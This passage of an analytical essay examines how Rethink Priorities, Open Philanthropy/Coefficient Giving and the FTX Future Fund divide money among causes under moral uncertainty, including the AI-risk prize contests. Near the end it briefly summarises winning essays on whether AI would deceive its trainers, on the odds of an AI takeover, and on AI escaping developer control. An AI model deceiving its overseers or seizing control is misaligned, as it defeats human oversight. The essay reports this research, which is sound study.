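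The Nash result changed because only one project's value rose tenfold, which moved that project up the rankings under worldviews that give weight to future people. Multiplying all of a worldview's values by ten would have left the Nash bargain unchanged. The rankings under person-affecting views stayed the same. A factor of ten is well within the range of serious disagreement, as Thorstad's results for different levels of risk show.

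### Where the tool's numbers come from

All these runs use made-up inputs. Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly because they produced intuitive rankings of the projects, so the results partly reflect those intuitions. With a large enough scale, even the tool's arts charity, Artists without Borders, ranks first under almost every worldview.

The researchers don't really dispute this. They say their main purpose was educational, that they struggled to agree on the numbers even after many hours of discussion, and that users can change them. Rethink Priorities' *Distributing Movement Building Resources*, a later application of the tool, says they do not endorse some of its key settings. That is a fair defence of a teaching tool, but it means no donor should take the default split as advice.

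The designers also chose the common scale for worldviews. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the procedures, concedes that the recommendations of expected choiceworthiness may be "a mere artifact of differences in scale". Voting arguably avoids this problem, but it requires other arbitrary choices. For example, Davis says there is no natural threshold for how close an allocation must be to a delegate's ideal before the delegate approves of it.

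### From invented projects to real funds

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them according to a new model. The new model replaces the invented projects with eight real funds, of which two work on global health, three on animal welfare, and one each on nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI. The AI money goes to Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, so the model can change how much AI safety gets, but Longview decides which work to support.

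For each fund, the researchers estimate what a dollar achieves now and how quickly that falls as the fund gets more money. They then score the funds under each of fourteen worldviews. At launch, they used each of nine procedures to divide an imaginary $200 million among the funds, $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's score whenever it received money. The recommended split was an average of the nine results, weighted by the researchers' confidence in each procedure. The current version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, uses six procedures.

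Averaging protects donors against choosing a bad procedure. It also makes a mixed portfolio almost inevitable, because AI can get the whole budget only if every procedure with any weight gives it the whole budget. So the model's recommendation to diversify is weak evidence that diversification is right.

A reader of the launch announcement said animal welfare's share was 46% and doubted that this made sense given how fast AI was advancing. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share to the number of animals that can suffer, the low cost of helping some of them, and effects that are easier to observe than a reduction in catastrophic risk.

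### What moves AI's share

One important input is the weight a worldview gives to effects more than 500 years away. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, explained in reply to a reader that any weight meaningfully above zero gives catastrophic-risk funds very large scores. But five of the fourteen worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything after 100 years, and this kept that one input from determining the whole budget.

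Caring about the far future doesn't always favour AI safety. Duffy pointed out that a highly risk-averse worldview that gives just 1% weight to the distant future might reject some catastrophic-risk funds, because they could raise existential risk and the harm would be permanent.

At launch, the model cut the value of every fund outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe or make the fund's work pointless. Davis arrived at 40% by informally asking several people, including some at AI laboratories, and adding his own judgement. He reported that even raising the discount to 90% gave AI safety little extra money, and that it reduced the total for catastrophic risks because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work.

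Going from 40% to 90% makes a dollar of AI work six times more valuable relative to a dollar for any other cause. AI's share hardly moved, which Davis attributed partly to diminishing returns and partly to the fact that a worldview that penalizes long shots still does so after the change. In this model, attitudes to risk could hold down AI's share even when the case for AI work became much stronger.

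The split among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons is more fragile. It depends on how much of the total extinction risk each accounts for, and Rethink Priorities says small changes in these estimates can move a significant share of the allocation. On the fund's home page, *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in this part of the split than in the rest.

The launch model largely took the time of perils hypothesis for granted and did not hedge against its being false. Duffy listed this as a weakness, though she said the assumption made the calculation tractable and matched the views of many people who work on these risks. If Thorstad is right, the model overrates AI safety on every worldview that counts the far future, and giving those worldviews fewer seats would not correct the estimate.

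The launch model also mixed doubts about values with doubts about facts. A worldview's zero for the far future could mean either that future people don't matter or that nobody can predict what would help them, and Duffy acknowledged that the model separated these badly. The current version has separate settings for effects that fade and effects that nobody can predict, and a separate weight for years lived by people born later. A donor can now reject longtermist values without claiming that the future is unpredictable, or vice versa.

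### Who makes the guesses

Using real funds still involves guesswork. Duffy estimated that a dollar spent on cage-free campaigns helps about 10 hens, based on two sources. An outside evaluator's range was 2 to 44 hens, and the campaigning charity's figure was 2. She multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15 because campaigns also speed up reform, then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably achieves less than past ones did. She called the cut a rough guess. The estimate affects AI's share because animal welfare competes for the same money.

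Nick Laing, another reader, worried about who was making such judgements. Using an analysis by the AI model Claude, he argued that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that Laing had the wrong list of people, and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He added that he considered no effective altruism organisation unbiased on this question, including his own, which was why his organisation published its assumptions. Laing answered that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices could be high quality and still lean one way. I think Laing is right about that, though publishing the assumptions lets critics challenge individual choices.

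The list of worldviews is also short. It still omits virtue ethics, and it lacked one reader's preferred theory, W. D. Ross's ethics of several basic duties. That reader's credence in consequentialism was far below the model's 60%. Users can enter their own worldviews, but Rethink Priorities admits that its versions of non-consequentialist theories are only proxies. The model needs a single number for each fund, and a theory about what is permissible may not provide one.

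### The money that followed

Nenadov Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund's first round divided more than $700,000 among the recipient funds, following the model's recommended split. The model usually allocates money in $2 million steps, so the whole round was smaller than one step. Rethink Priorities still applies the split recommended for $200 million to small gifts, because it treats each donor as part of one very large donor.

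This is a documented case of a formal model of moral uncertainty directing real donations, some of them to AI safety. Whether it increased the money for AI safety depends on where the donors would otherwise have given. Even if all $700,000 had gone to AI, it would have been less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient has made grants to Rethink Priorities and commissioned research from it, but that doesn't show that Coefficient has used the model to set its own AI budget.

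## Funder documents: worldview diversification at Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's policy for dividing money between causes is older and much less formal than Rethink Priorities' models. Then called Open Philanthropy, it published the policy in December 2016, the year it made AI risk a major priority. It called the policy worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each of several plausible worldviews instead of backing only the best guess. It has kept the name but changed the list of worldviews and the main reason for dividing the money.

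### The case for a single best guess

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) began with the case against diversifying. At the time, GiveWell estimated that bednets saved one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each.

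A funder who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a human's therefore does 10,000 times as much good with the campaigns. If she values the human year 100 times as highly, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do none. The two causes are roughly equal only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years. Karnofsky thought the true ratio was unlikely to fall in such a narrow range. He expected similar gaps between catastrophic risks and other causes, though he found those harder to quantify.

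One worldview is probably a far better guide than the rest, and a funder who maximises expected value should back whichever looks best. Investors diversify because they fear ruin, but Karnofsky pointed out that a philanthropist who fails to do any good doesn't go bankrupt. He wanted Open Philanthropy to accept the risk of failure.

Karnofsky nevertheless favoured dividing the money if the funder finds several worldviews highly plausible and if putting everything into one would bring steeply diminishing returns. He thought any of the leading worldviews might look misguided after better reflection on facts already known, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each still rejected it. Some longtermists replied that the far future should come first even if their arguments had a 99% chance of being wrong. Karnofsky thought this left them no realistic way to change their minds.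 He admitted that he found uncertainty between worldviews difficult to model, but he placed the plausible ones "in the same ballpark of expected value". His case for dividing the money depends heavily on that judgement, and nobody who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's 4,000-fold advantage for AI safety can share it.

### Ten worldviews and diminishing returns

Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk or farm animal welfare. Beyond that point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

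In a footnote, Open Philanthropy applied this guess to ten worldviews. Suppose a certain sum does 1 unit of good under each of nine worldviews and 5 units under the favourite. Giving that sum to each of the ten produces 5 + 9 = 14 units. Giving ten times the sum to the favourite produces 5 × 2 = 10 units. Spreading the money evenly therefore does 1.4 times as much good as concentrating it.

An even split is not the best one, however. To find the best split, assume that multiplying the money by x always multiplies the good by x^α. Since ten times the money does twice the good, 10^α = 2, so α = log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. If the favourite gets a and each of the others gets b, the funder maximises

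5a^0.301 + 9b^0.301, where a + 9b = 10.

At the best split, moving a dollar from one worldview to another cannot raise the total, so 5a^−0.699 = b^−0.699. This gives a/b = 5^(1/0.699) = 10. The favourite gets 10/19 of the money, about 53%, and each of the others gets about 5%. The total rises to 15.7 units.

The result is sensitive to how much better the favourite is:

| Favourite's advantage | Good from an even split | Good from backing only the favourite | Good from the best split | Favourite's share of the best split |
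|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 | 4 | 11.2 | 23% |
| 5 times | 14 | 10 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 10 times | 19 | 20 | 24.5 | 75% |
| 100 times | 109 | 200 | 201.7 | 99% |

Splitting a budget evenly among ten worldviews beats giving it all to the favourite only if the favourite is less than nine times as good as the others. If it is 100 times as good, even the best possible split produces less than 1% more value than funding the favourite alone. If it is 4,000 times as good, the best split of a $1 billion budget gives the other nine worldviews about $63,000 between them. Karnofsky acknowledged that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

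The split also depends on how steeply returns fall. If ten times the money did five times the good, a favourite with a fivefold advantage would get 96% of the budget. If returns didn't fall at all, it would get everything. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* derives the same result for a funder who is unsure which cause is best.

Open Philanthropy also considered what happens if its estimates are badly wrong. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but the funder doesn't know which. If she spreads her money evenly, she is certain to include the valuable one and achieves at least 1,008 units. If she backs only her favourite, she has a one in ten chance of having picked it and achieves about 208 units on average. This argument for diversification depends on the same assumption of diminishing returns. If ten times the money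 did ten times the good, backing only the favourite would achieve about 1,040 units on average, slightly more than spreading.

Karnofsky's guess about tens of millions of dollars covered roughly the following decade, which is now ending. If returns on AI safety spending still began to flatten at $50 million a year, the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 would do only about 2.5 times as much good as the first $50 million. But the field now has many more groups that can use large grants, so returns probably start to flatten at a much higher level of spending. Without a current estimate of that level, the argument can't support any particular AI budget.

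### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky's other main argument avoids putting the worldviews on a common scale. He imagined people whose values differ so deeply that no evidence would bring them to agree. They negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, knowing their own values but not how much money each of them will have. They might accept a rule that anyone who becomes far richer than the rest must support everyone's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns.

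The diminishing-returns example shows why they would sign. Suppose one of ten people, chosen at random, will receive ten times the basic sum and the others nothing. Without an agreement, each has a 10% chance of achieving 2 units for her own cause, an average of 0.2. If they agree to split the money evenly, each achieves 1 unit for certain. The person chosen then achieves half of what she could have without the agreement, but each person's average result is five times higher.

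Each person compares outcomes only for her own cause, so nobody has to weigh hens against future generations. A longtermist gains by the same proportion as everyone else, however high she thinks the stakes are. This argument can therefore justify dividing the money broadly even if AI safety looks thousands of times better than bednets on one worldview, whereas the expected-value argument fails in that case.

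The case for the agreement still depends on diminishing returns. Without them, each person's cause would achieve 1 unit on average with or without the agreement, and only someone averse to risk would have a reason to sign. The agreement is also hypothetical, and its terms depend on which worldviews are included. Karnofsky included only those that Open Philanthropy found appealing. He suggested that the parties might ask the rich person to favour neglected causes, where her money could transform a field. That would have helped AI safety more in 2016, when it had few donors, than it would now.

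Several of Karnofsky's remaining reasons were practical and did not depend on doubt about values. Building staff and knowledge in many fields would let Open Philanthropy change direction quickly if its views changed. It could also advise donors with different priorities, and outsiders would find its motives easier to understand. Finally, it could better judge its own record. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy's AI work was more likely than not to have no impact, so it would learn little from a failure there. But if it backed ten unrelated causes, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

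In 2016 Open Philanthropy had enough money to make every grant that met its standards, so it did not yet use the policy to ration money, and an additional grant for AI safety did not take money from another cause. It set those standards roughly, using direct cash transfers to poor people as a benchmark where it could. It funded "reasonably strong" opportunities in causes it considered especially promising or neglected, and looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere.

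### Buckets, outliers and deals

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into buckets, one for each worldview, and spending each bucket by that worldview's own standard. The three main worldviews it had in mind were long-termist, near-termist human-centric, and near-termist animal-inclusive. It had previously used one benchmark to decide whether to make a grant or save the money. Under the new plan, staff would compare a long-termist grant only with the last long-termist dollar they would otherwise spend.

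The near-termist and long-termist buckets could overlap. A near-termist might count only benefits that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, or might count future people but cap them at 10 to 100 times the number alive today. By Benjamin Todd's estimate, the capped number is still enough to make existential risk the top priority, so a near-termist who used the cap could spend the near-termist bucket on AI safety.

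Open Philanthropy also wanted to protect what it called outlier opportunities. It suggested that a funder torn between two worldviews should give up an ordinary amount of good according to one to achieve an unusually large amount according to the other. Its example was a $100 million budget for cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's charities. It used the prices from its chicken comparison, which make the campaigns 2,500 times better value.

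Now suppose that $1 million for a rare-disease treatment would improve 2 million human years. That is 2 years per dollar, a thousand times better than the usual human charity but only 40% as good as the campaigns. A funder who maximised expected value would turn it down. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it, which would take only 1% of the campaigns' money.

A funder's first spending on any worldview might often count as an outlier opportunity, because it pays for staff and the very best grants. On that reading, Open Philanthropy should have had an AI programme even if it mostly rejected longtermism, and kept funding health even if it mostly accepted it. The principle sets a minimum for each cause but doesn't show how to divide the next $100 million.

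To adjust the shares above that minimum, Open Philanthropy considered imaginary deals between advocates of the different worldviews. For example, they might agree that long-termist buckets would get more if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next century rose above some level, and near-termist buckets would get more if it fell below another. A funder could also enforce a deal that the advocates would have made before anyone knew about particular risks. If AI then turned out to be more dangerous than they would have expected, AI safety would get more money.

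Open Philanthropy believed this condition probably held. If its views on transformative AI were right, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future. So a hedge over values could increase AI funding. But the 2018 update gave no figures for the risk levels or starting shares, so an outsider cannot tell how much extra money the deal would justify.

### The 2018 forecasts

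The update made several checkable predictions. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of available capital for long-termist buckets, and about 10% for "straightforward charity". It also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year for policy causes and another $50 million a year for scientific research, each for about five years or more. It did not plan to shrink its work on farm animals.

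The long-termist forecast is surprising because Karnofsky, who wrote the update, still leaned against giving great weight to bringing a large, happy future population into existence. But he thought he might be wrong, that the stakes would be enormous if he was, and that other philanthropists were neglecting unusually good opportunities. Because of the hedge, Open Philanthropy planned to spend more on catastrophic risks than it would have if it had acted on his moral intuitions alone, but less than if it had maximised expected value, which it thought would probably lead it to put nearly everything into long-termist causes.

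Straightforward charity meant giving that clearly helps people in need, without exotic reasoning or much danger of self-deception, and in practice it meant following GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky admitted that he had no fully satisfying argument for giving it 10%, but he considered less than 1% clearly too small and more than 50% clearly too large. He would trust a funder more if it made such gifts, and other board members worried about self-deception if all the work became too ambitious. Open Philanthropy planned to spend half of the 10% as a fixed share of each year's giving and let GiveWell help decide when to spend the rest. For 2017, this came to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities.

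These 2018 percentages are forecasts of what staff would recommend for capital that Open Philanthropy expected to give away over many years. Checking whether the money followed them requires grant records, and one year's grants cannot confirm or refute them. Open Philanthropy planned to collect staff members' credences and preferred shares, but left the final decision to the funders of Good Ventures. Donors can also set their own limits on what they fund. In a later comment, Berger, who now runs the organisation, wrote that Good Ventures had become open again to work on the moral status of AI systems, and to some right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

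### Two chief executives and a cap on large numbers

In June 2021, Open Philanthropy split its leadership by worldview. Karnofsky took charge of the longtermist grants, and Alexander Berger became co-chief executive in charge of Global Health and Wellbeing, which also included farm animals. Staff judged longtermist grants by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future, and Berger's grants by gains in health and well-being.

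Open Philanthropy later renamed its longtermist side Global Catastrophic Risks and changed the standard for its grants. *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* describes judging a grant by how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people. A refuge for a few survivors would do well by the longtermist standard but badly by the new one. Technical work to stop an AI system from killing everyone would do well by both, which may be why Open Philanthropy could change the standard while most of its AI funding stayed the same.

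Berger gave a less philosophical defence of the policy in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. He said a funder can find the reasoning behind a cause compelling without being ready to go "all in" on it. He added that a funder who multiplies out the probabilities for animal welfare tends to end up giving it either all the money or none. He did not have a rigorous argument for giving it only some of the money, but he didn't consider that a devastating objection, because he trusted philosophy a little less than some of his colleagues might.

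Berger preferred to have few worldviews, since a funder who creates a new one for every disagreement can no longer compare anything. His example was advocacy for economic growth. Open Philanthropy's estimates suggested that it might be competitive with GiveWell's charities, so it could stay in the same portfolio. If the estimates had been a million times higher, he would have considered giving growth a separate share of perhaps 20%, a figure he called totally made up.

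On this account, a separate share works as a cap on a cause whose estimated value is so large that it would otherwise take over the budget. AI safety fits this description well. Its estimated value is astronomical, so it gets a large share, but the policy reserves the rest of the budget for other causes. The policy hedges against bad reasoning at least as much as against bad values. Berger thought the two sides of the organisation differed less over values than over how to reason under uncertainty.

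Berger also said in the interview that the longtermist team was spending significantly less than its budget because it didn't know where to put the money. The supply of grants that the staff considered good enough limited AI safety spending, so a somewhat larger or smaller share for longtermism would have made little difference to the team's grants that year. That is much less likely to be true now that AI commitments exceed $1 billion a year.

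In November 2021, Open Philanthropy replaced its 10% plan for straightforward charity with explicit amounts of $300 million for that year, up from $100 million in 2020, and a tentative $500 million for each of the next two years (Berger, 2021, *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*). Berger cited growth in Open Philanthropy's assets and in the opportunities GiveWell had found. He also cited a change in values, because Open Philanthropy had begun to give more weight to saving lives relative to raising incomes. *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* (2023) announced a return to $100 million a year and a higher funding bar.

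Meanwhile Open Philanthropy was comparing causes within Berger's portfolio more often. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger described a more unified way of estimating the return on grants. Open Philanthropy had chosen its American policy causes years earlier, partly to gain experience with different kinds of work. It now reconsidered those causes and spun off criminal justice reform into an independent organisation with $50 million in initial funding. Causes on the health side had to compete with one another more directly, but not with AI safety.

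### Four worldviews and no formula

Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews:

- Global health and wellbeing generally gives priority to evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
- Global catastrophic risk covers unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and technological progress emphasises improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
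- The animal-inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals.

Science has been promoted from a practical allocation to a worldview of its own.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy wanted a research programme mainly because the expertise would be useful whichever worldview turned out to be right. The 10% allocation for straightforward charity no longer appears.

The order of the reasons has also changed. Karnofsky began his 2016 case with expected value and diminishing returns. Coefficient now begins with incommensurability, the idea that the worldviews can't be compared on a common scale. For example, some people may think that treating human and animal suffering alike misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering, and no conversion rate would settle that disagreement. Coefficient calls incommensurability controversial. It gives diminishing returns second, as a reason to diversify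 even if a common scale exists, and no longer includes the veil of ignorance argument.

Coefficient says it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard. Taken literally, this should make AI safety's share less sensitive to the size of the future. In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to give a worldview extra money if it had more value at stake, which helped longtermism. But if the worldviews have no common scale, nobody can say which has more at stake.

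It is hard to tell whether the new reasoning has affected any budget. Coefficient publishes no credences and disclaims any "precise formula", so almost any division of money among the four worldviews would be consistent with its policy. The 2018 forecasts were rough but could be proved wrong.

The policy also covers only some of the money Coefficient now influences. Donors can support one of its funds directly, which Coefficient thinks can make sense for smaller donors and those with a strong conviction. If many new donors choose only the AI fund, spending on AI safety will rise without anyone weighing it against the other worldviews.

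### Fixed budgets and inconsistent exchange rates

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, objected in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (NunoSempere, 2023) to a simple form of the policy in which each cause gets a fixed amount every year. Sempere points out that a funder's choices reveal how she values one cause relative to another. If the amounts stay fixed while the opportunities change, those relative values will change from year to year for no good reason.

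Suppose that a funder gives $100 million a year to health and $100 million a year to AI safety. The last $1 million in each budget achieves the following:

| | Lives saved by the last $1 million for health | Cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe from the last $1 million for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 10 in a billion |
| Year 2 | 100 | 30 in a billion |

She treats a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk as worth 20 lives in the first year and about 3 in the second. If she moves $1 million from AI safety to health in the first year and $1 million back in the second, she saves 100 more lives and cuts the risk by a further 20 in a billion without spending more. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it is better by at least one standard and worse by none. This one is better by both, so she should want it whatever she thinks of longtermism.

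The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the fixed yearly amounts cause the problem. A funder with only one worldview would have the same problem if she could not move money between years. In the example, the funder could save $1 million of the AI budget in the first year and spend it in the second, and do the reverse with the health budget. The gains would be the same, without any trade between the two budgets.

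Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan gave each bucket its own standard for spending now or saving for later. GiveWell used some of that freedom in 2021, when it planned to carry about $110 million into the next year because it expected to find better opportunities. Sempere accepted Ngo's point about saving, and had said from the start that Open Philanthropy's scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticised. But he disliked relative values that depended on bargaining or on circumstances. He also found it odd that a foundation with essentially one funder would behave like several people with separate budgets. Ngo answered that one person can hold several worldviews.

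Sempere pressed the point by asking whether the whole animal budget would go to the koala in a world with only one koala left. Michael St. Jules, another commenter, replied that it would if the funder assigned budgets to causes, but not if she assigned them to worldviews. People with an animal-inclusive worldview also care about humans, so they would help humans once helping animals became absurdly expensive. He added that Sempere's preferred solution, a consistent set of relative values, assumes that the funder has such values to discover. That assumption leaves the problem of comparing values across moral theories unsolved.

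Karthik Tadepalli argued that organisations could hardly survive if funding for animal welfare swung between $100 million, $20 million and $300 million from one year to the next. Sempere agreed and suggested that the funder could rebalance every few years.

Sempere estimated that better comparisons between causes would cost less than $10 million to develop, which is very little for a foundation worth tens of billions. But he admitted that the estimates behind such comparisons are very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work. This weakens the objection for AI. The example depends on the funder noticing that AI grants have become three times as effective. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten what those grants achieve, so she might easily move the money in the wrong direction.

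Loans between worldviews might also never be repaid. Ngo imagined AI safety advocates who grow more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay it when they feel calmer. This would undermine the separate budgets, which exist partly to protect other causes in case the AI advocates are wrong. He suggested making the advocates state in advance what would make them more or less alarmed. The deals Open Philanthropy considered in 2018 would need the same safeguard, because they too would send more money to long-termist causes as estimates of the risk went up.

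### Whether the worldviews justify the spending

The philosopher Richard Chappell approves of dividing the money but objects to the list of worldviews. In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, he takes Open Philanthropy's list to be longtermism and two kinds of near-termism, one that includes animals and one that covers only humans. He doubts that this list can justify substantial support for ordinary global health charities, which have to compete with both animal welfare and existential risk reduction.

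Global health comes out ahead only if the funder leaves out both animals and future people. Campaigns for hens look far better than bednets if she counts animals, and AI safety does if she counts the distant future. If she gives even odds to counting each and treats the two questions as independent, half her credence goes to longtermism, a quarter to the animal-inclusive near-term view and only a quarter to the view that favours bednets. That last share shrinks further if she finds it hard to defend ignoring animals.

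Open Philanthropy had partly anticipated this. In 2018 it saw no good evidence for being confident that animals lack consciousness, so its human-centric view had to rest on special obligations to humans or on distrust of speculative estimates. It also recognised that its worldviews might leave only trivial amounts for straightforward charity, so it planned to top up that share to 10%. The justification for much of the health spending therefore came from outside its list of worldviews.

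Chappell wanted to change the theory but leave the practice mostly as it was. Coefficient now describes global health more by its emphasis on evidence and feedback than by its exclusion of animals or future people, which partly meets his objection. But defining a worldview by its methods changes what it implies for AI safety. A funder who counts only people alive today can accept a speculative AI grant if it would save enough lives in expectation. A funder who insists on evidence would reject that grant, but might fund research on current AI systems, where she can at least see whether a technique fixes the fault it targets.

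Berger drew a similar distinction in his interview. He was enthusiastic about practical safety work on existing systems, but he didn't see how anyone could measure a grant's effect on existential risk, because nobody observes the level of risk. Hedging over methods could therefore change which AI safety work gets funded, even if total funding stayed the same. Open Philanthropy accepted in 2018 that near-term human interests alone might justify some work on catastrophic risks, but its plan still placed AI safety in the long-termist buckets.

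## Prize contests on AI timelines and AI risk

Ngo wanted AI safety advocates who borrow from other budgets to state in advance what would make them more or less alarmed. The FTX Future Fund in 2022 and Open Philanthropy in 2023 came close to doing this. They published estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to lead to catastrophe, and offered prizes for essays that changed those estimates.

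### The Future Fund's prizes

The Future Fund was the longtermist grantmaking arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI. They thought it quite possible that AI risk was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on it even more, or that the fund was working on the wrong aspects of it. They strongly suspected at least one of these was true, and finding out which would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

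The largest prizes depended on three probabilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly meant AI systems that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as much as such systems would.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses much of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
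| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of these questions or a standard critique of its estimates, $50,000 for each of the three most informative analyses, and several $15,000 prizes. These sums were small compared with the money at stake. A winning essay that improved the use of $300 million by more than 0.5% would be worth more than $1.5 million.

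The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he said they did not necessarily represent the views of his team or its funders. One commenter found it odd to offer so much money for changing one person's mind. Others, including Oliver Habryka, said they didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs explained his estimates, so they couldn't tell which arguments might persuade him.

Sempere, the critic of fixed budgets, objected to the thresholds. An essay that moved the estimate a tenth of the way would earn nothing for the shift, and an entrant with evidence on both sides had a reason to present only one. He preferred to pay for every shift in proportion to its size. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that large shifts are worth disproportionately more to a funder. Imagine a funder who gives 50% credence each to short and long AI timelines, and splits her money equally between work suited to each. If her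 credence in short timelines rises to 51%, she moves 1% of her budget, and the money she moves does slightly more good. If it rises to 60%, she moves ten times as much money, and each dollar gains about ten times as much. With logarithmic returns, the total gain from a new credence p is

p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

This is 0.0002 at 51% and 0.0201 at 60%, about a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that large shifts could be worth more, but still thought paying for information would distort entries less than paying for changed minds.

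The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that the fund could be persuaded at all. Beckstead's estimates drew on Open Philanthropy reports that outside experts had already reviewed. Nostalgebraist read all three reviews of a report on AI timelines as strongly negative, and also two of the three reviews that academic economists wrote of a report on explosive economic growth. One of these economists put the probability of such growth at about zero. Yet Karnofsky had written that the process strengthened his belief that this could be the most important century. Tom Davidson, who wrote both reports, replied that he had responded to every review, and that the reviewers of the timelines report mostly criticised its precision without saying whether its estimate was too high or too low.

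The contest was due to close on 23 December 2022, but FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes. Some people had already published essays, and LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists entries arguing in both directions, from *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* to *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The fund had promised prizes for essays that changed its views, but it collapsed before anyone could see whether it would acknowledge that an essay had done so.

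### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy did not want the work of entrants to the Future Fund's contest to go to waste, so it announced its own contest with different judges. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control was if AGI arrived by 2070. The six prizes totaled $225,000, less than half of one $500,000 Future Fund prize.

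The new rules had no thresholds. An essay could win by changing a judge's best estimate, by changing how the judge spread probability, or by showing what to research next. Judges based 67% of the score on how an essay affected their beliefs and 33% on how well it clarified concepts. These rules partly addressed David Johnston's complaint about the first contest. He had pointed out that two people can both put the risk at 50%, one because she has no idea and the other because she accepts a detailed theory of how AI will go wrong, but only the second has much guidance about what to fund.

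The judges were anonymous employees from both the longtermist and the global health sides of the organisation. According to the Open Philanthropy contest page, their probability estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. A shift as large as the gap between the judges' estimates would have been enough for a major prize under the Future Fund's criteria. An essay could therefore change one judge's estimate a lot and still leave it well within the range of her colleagues' estimates.

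### The winning essays

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions to its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. It named two winners at each of three prize levels (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for an argument from financial markets. They argued that people who expect AI to make them much richer or kill them have less reason to save, so such expectations should raise interest rates. Long-term rates were low, so either transformative AI was not close or the markets were wrong. The other $50,000 prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human abilities rose suddenly because of peculiarities of human evolution that AI training doesn't share, and that the human case is therefore no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become too capable for their developers to control.

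The $37,500 prizes went to David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff. Wheaton argued that an AI system would probably learn what its trainers wanted before it had long-term goals of its own to hide, so it was unlikely to deceive them. Freitas-Groff used the record of comparable events to make a starting estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI systems trained to imitate people are probably safe, because a good imitation of a person would not try to wipe out humanity. Alex Bates, the last winner, treated the overall risk as highly uncertain and argued that it is low in most of the plausible scenarios and that much of it comes from a few bad ones.

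Readers disputed several of the choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay but hadn't thought to enter it. Matthew Barnett agreed that investors did not expect transformative AI, but doubted that interest rates would rise if they did. He argued that investors who expected longer lives or feared missing a boom might save more, which would push rates down. Ted Sanders defended the essay, arguing that investors have a strong incentive to be right, so their indifference is at least some evidence.

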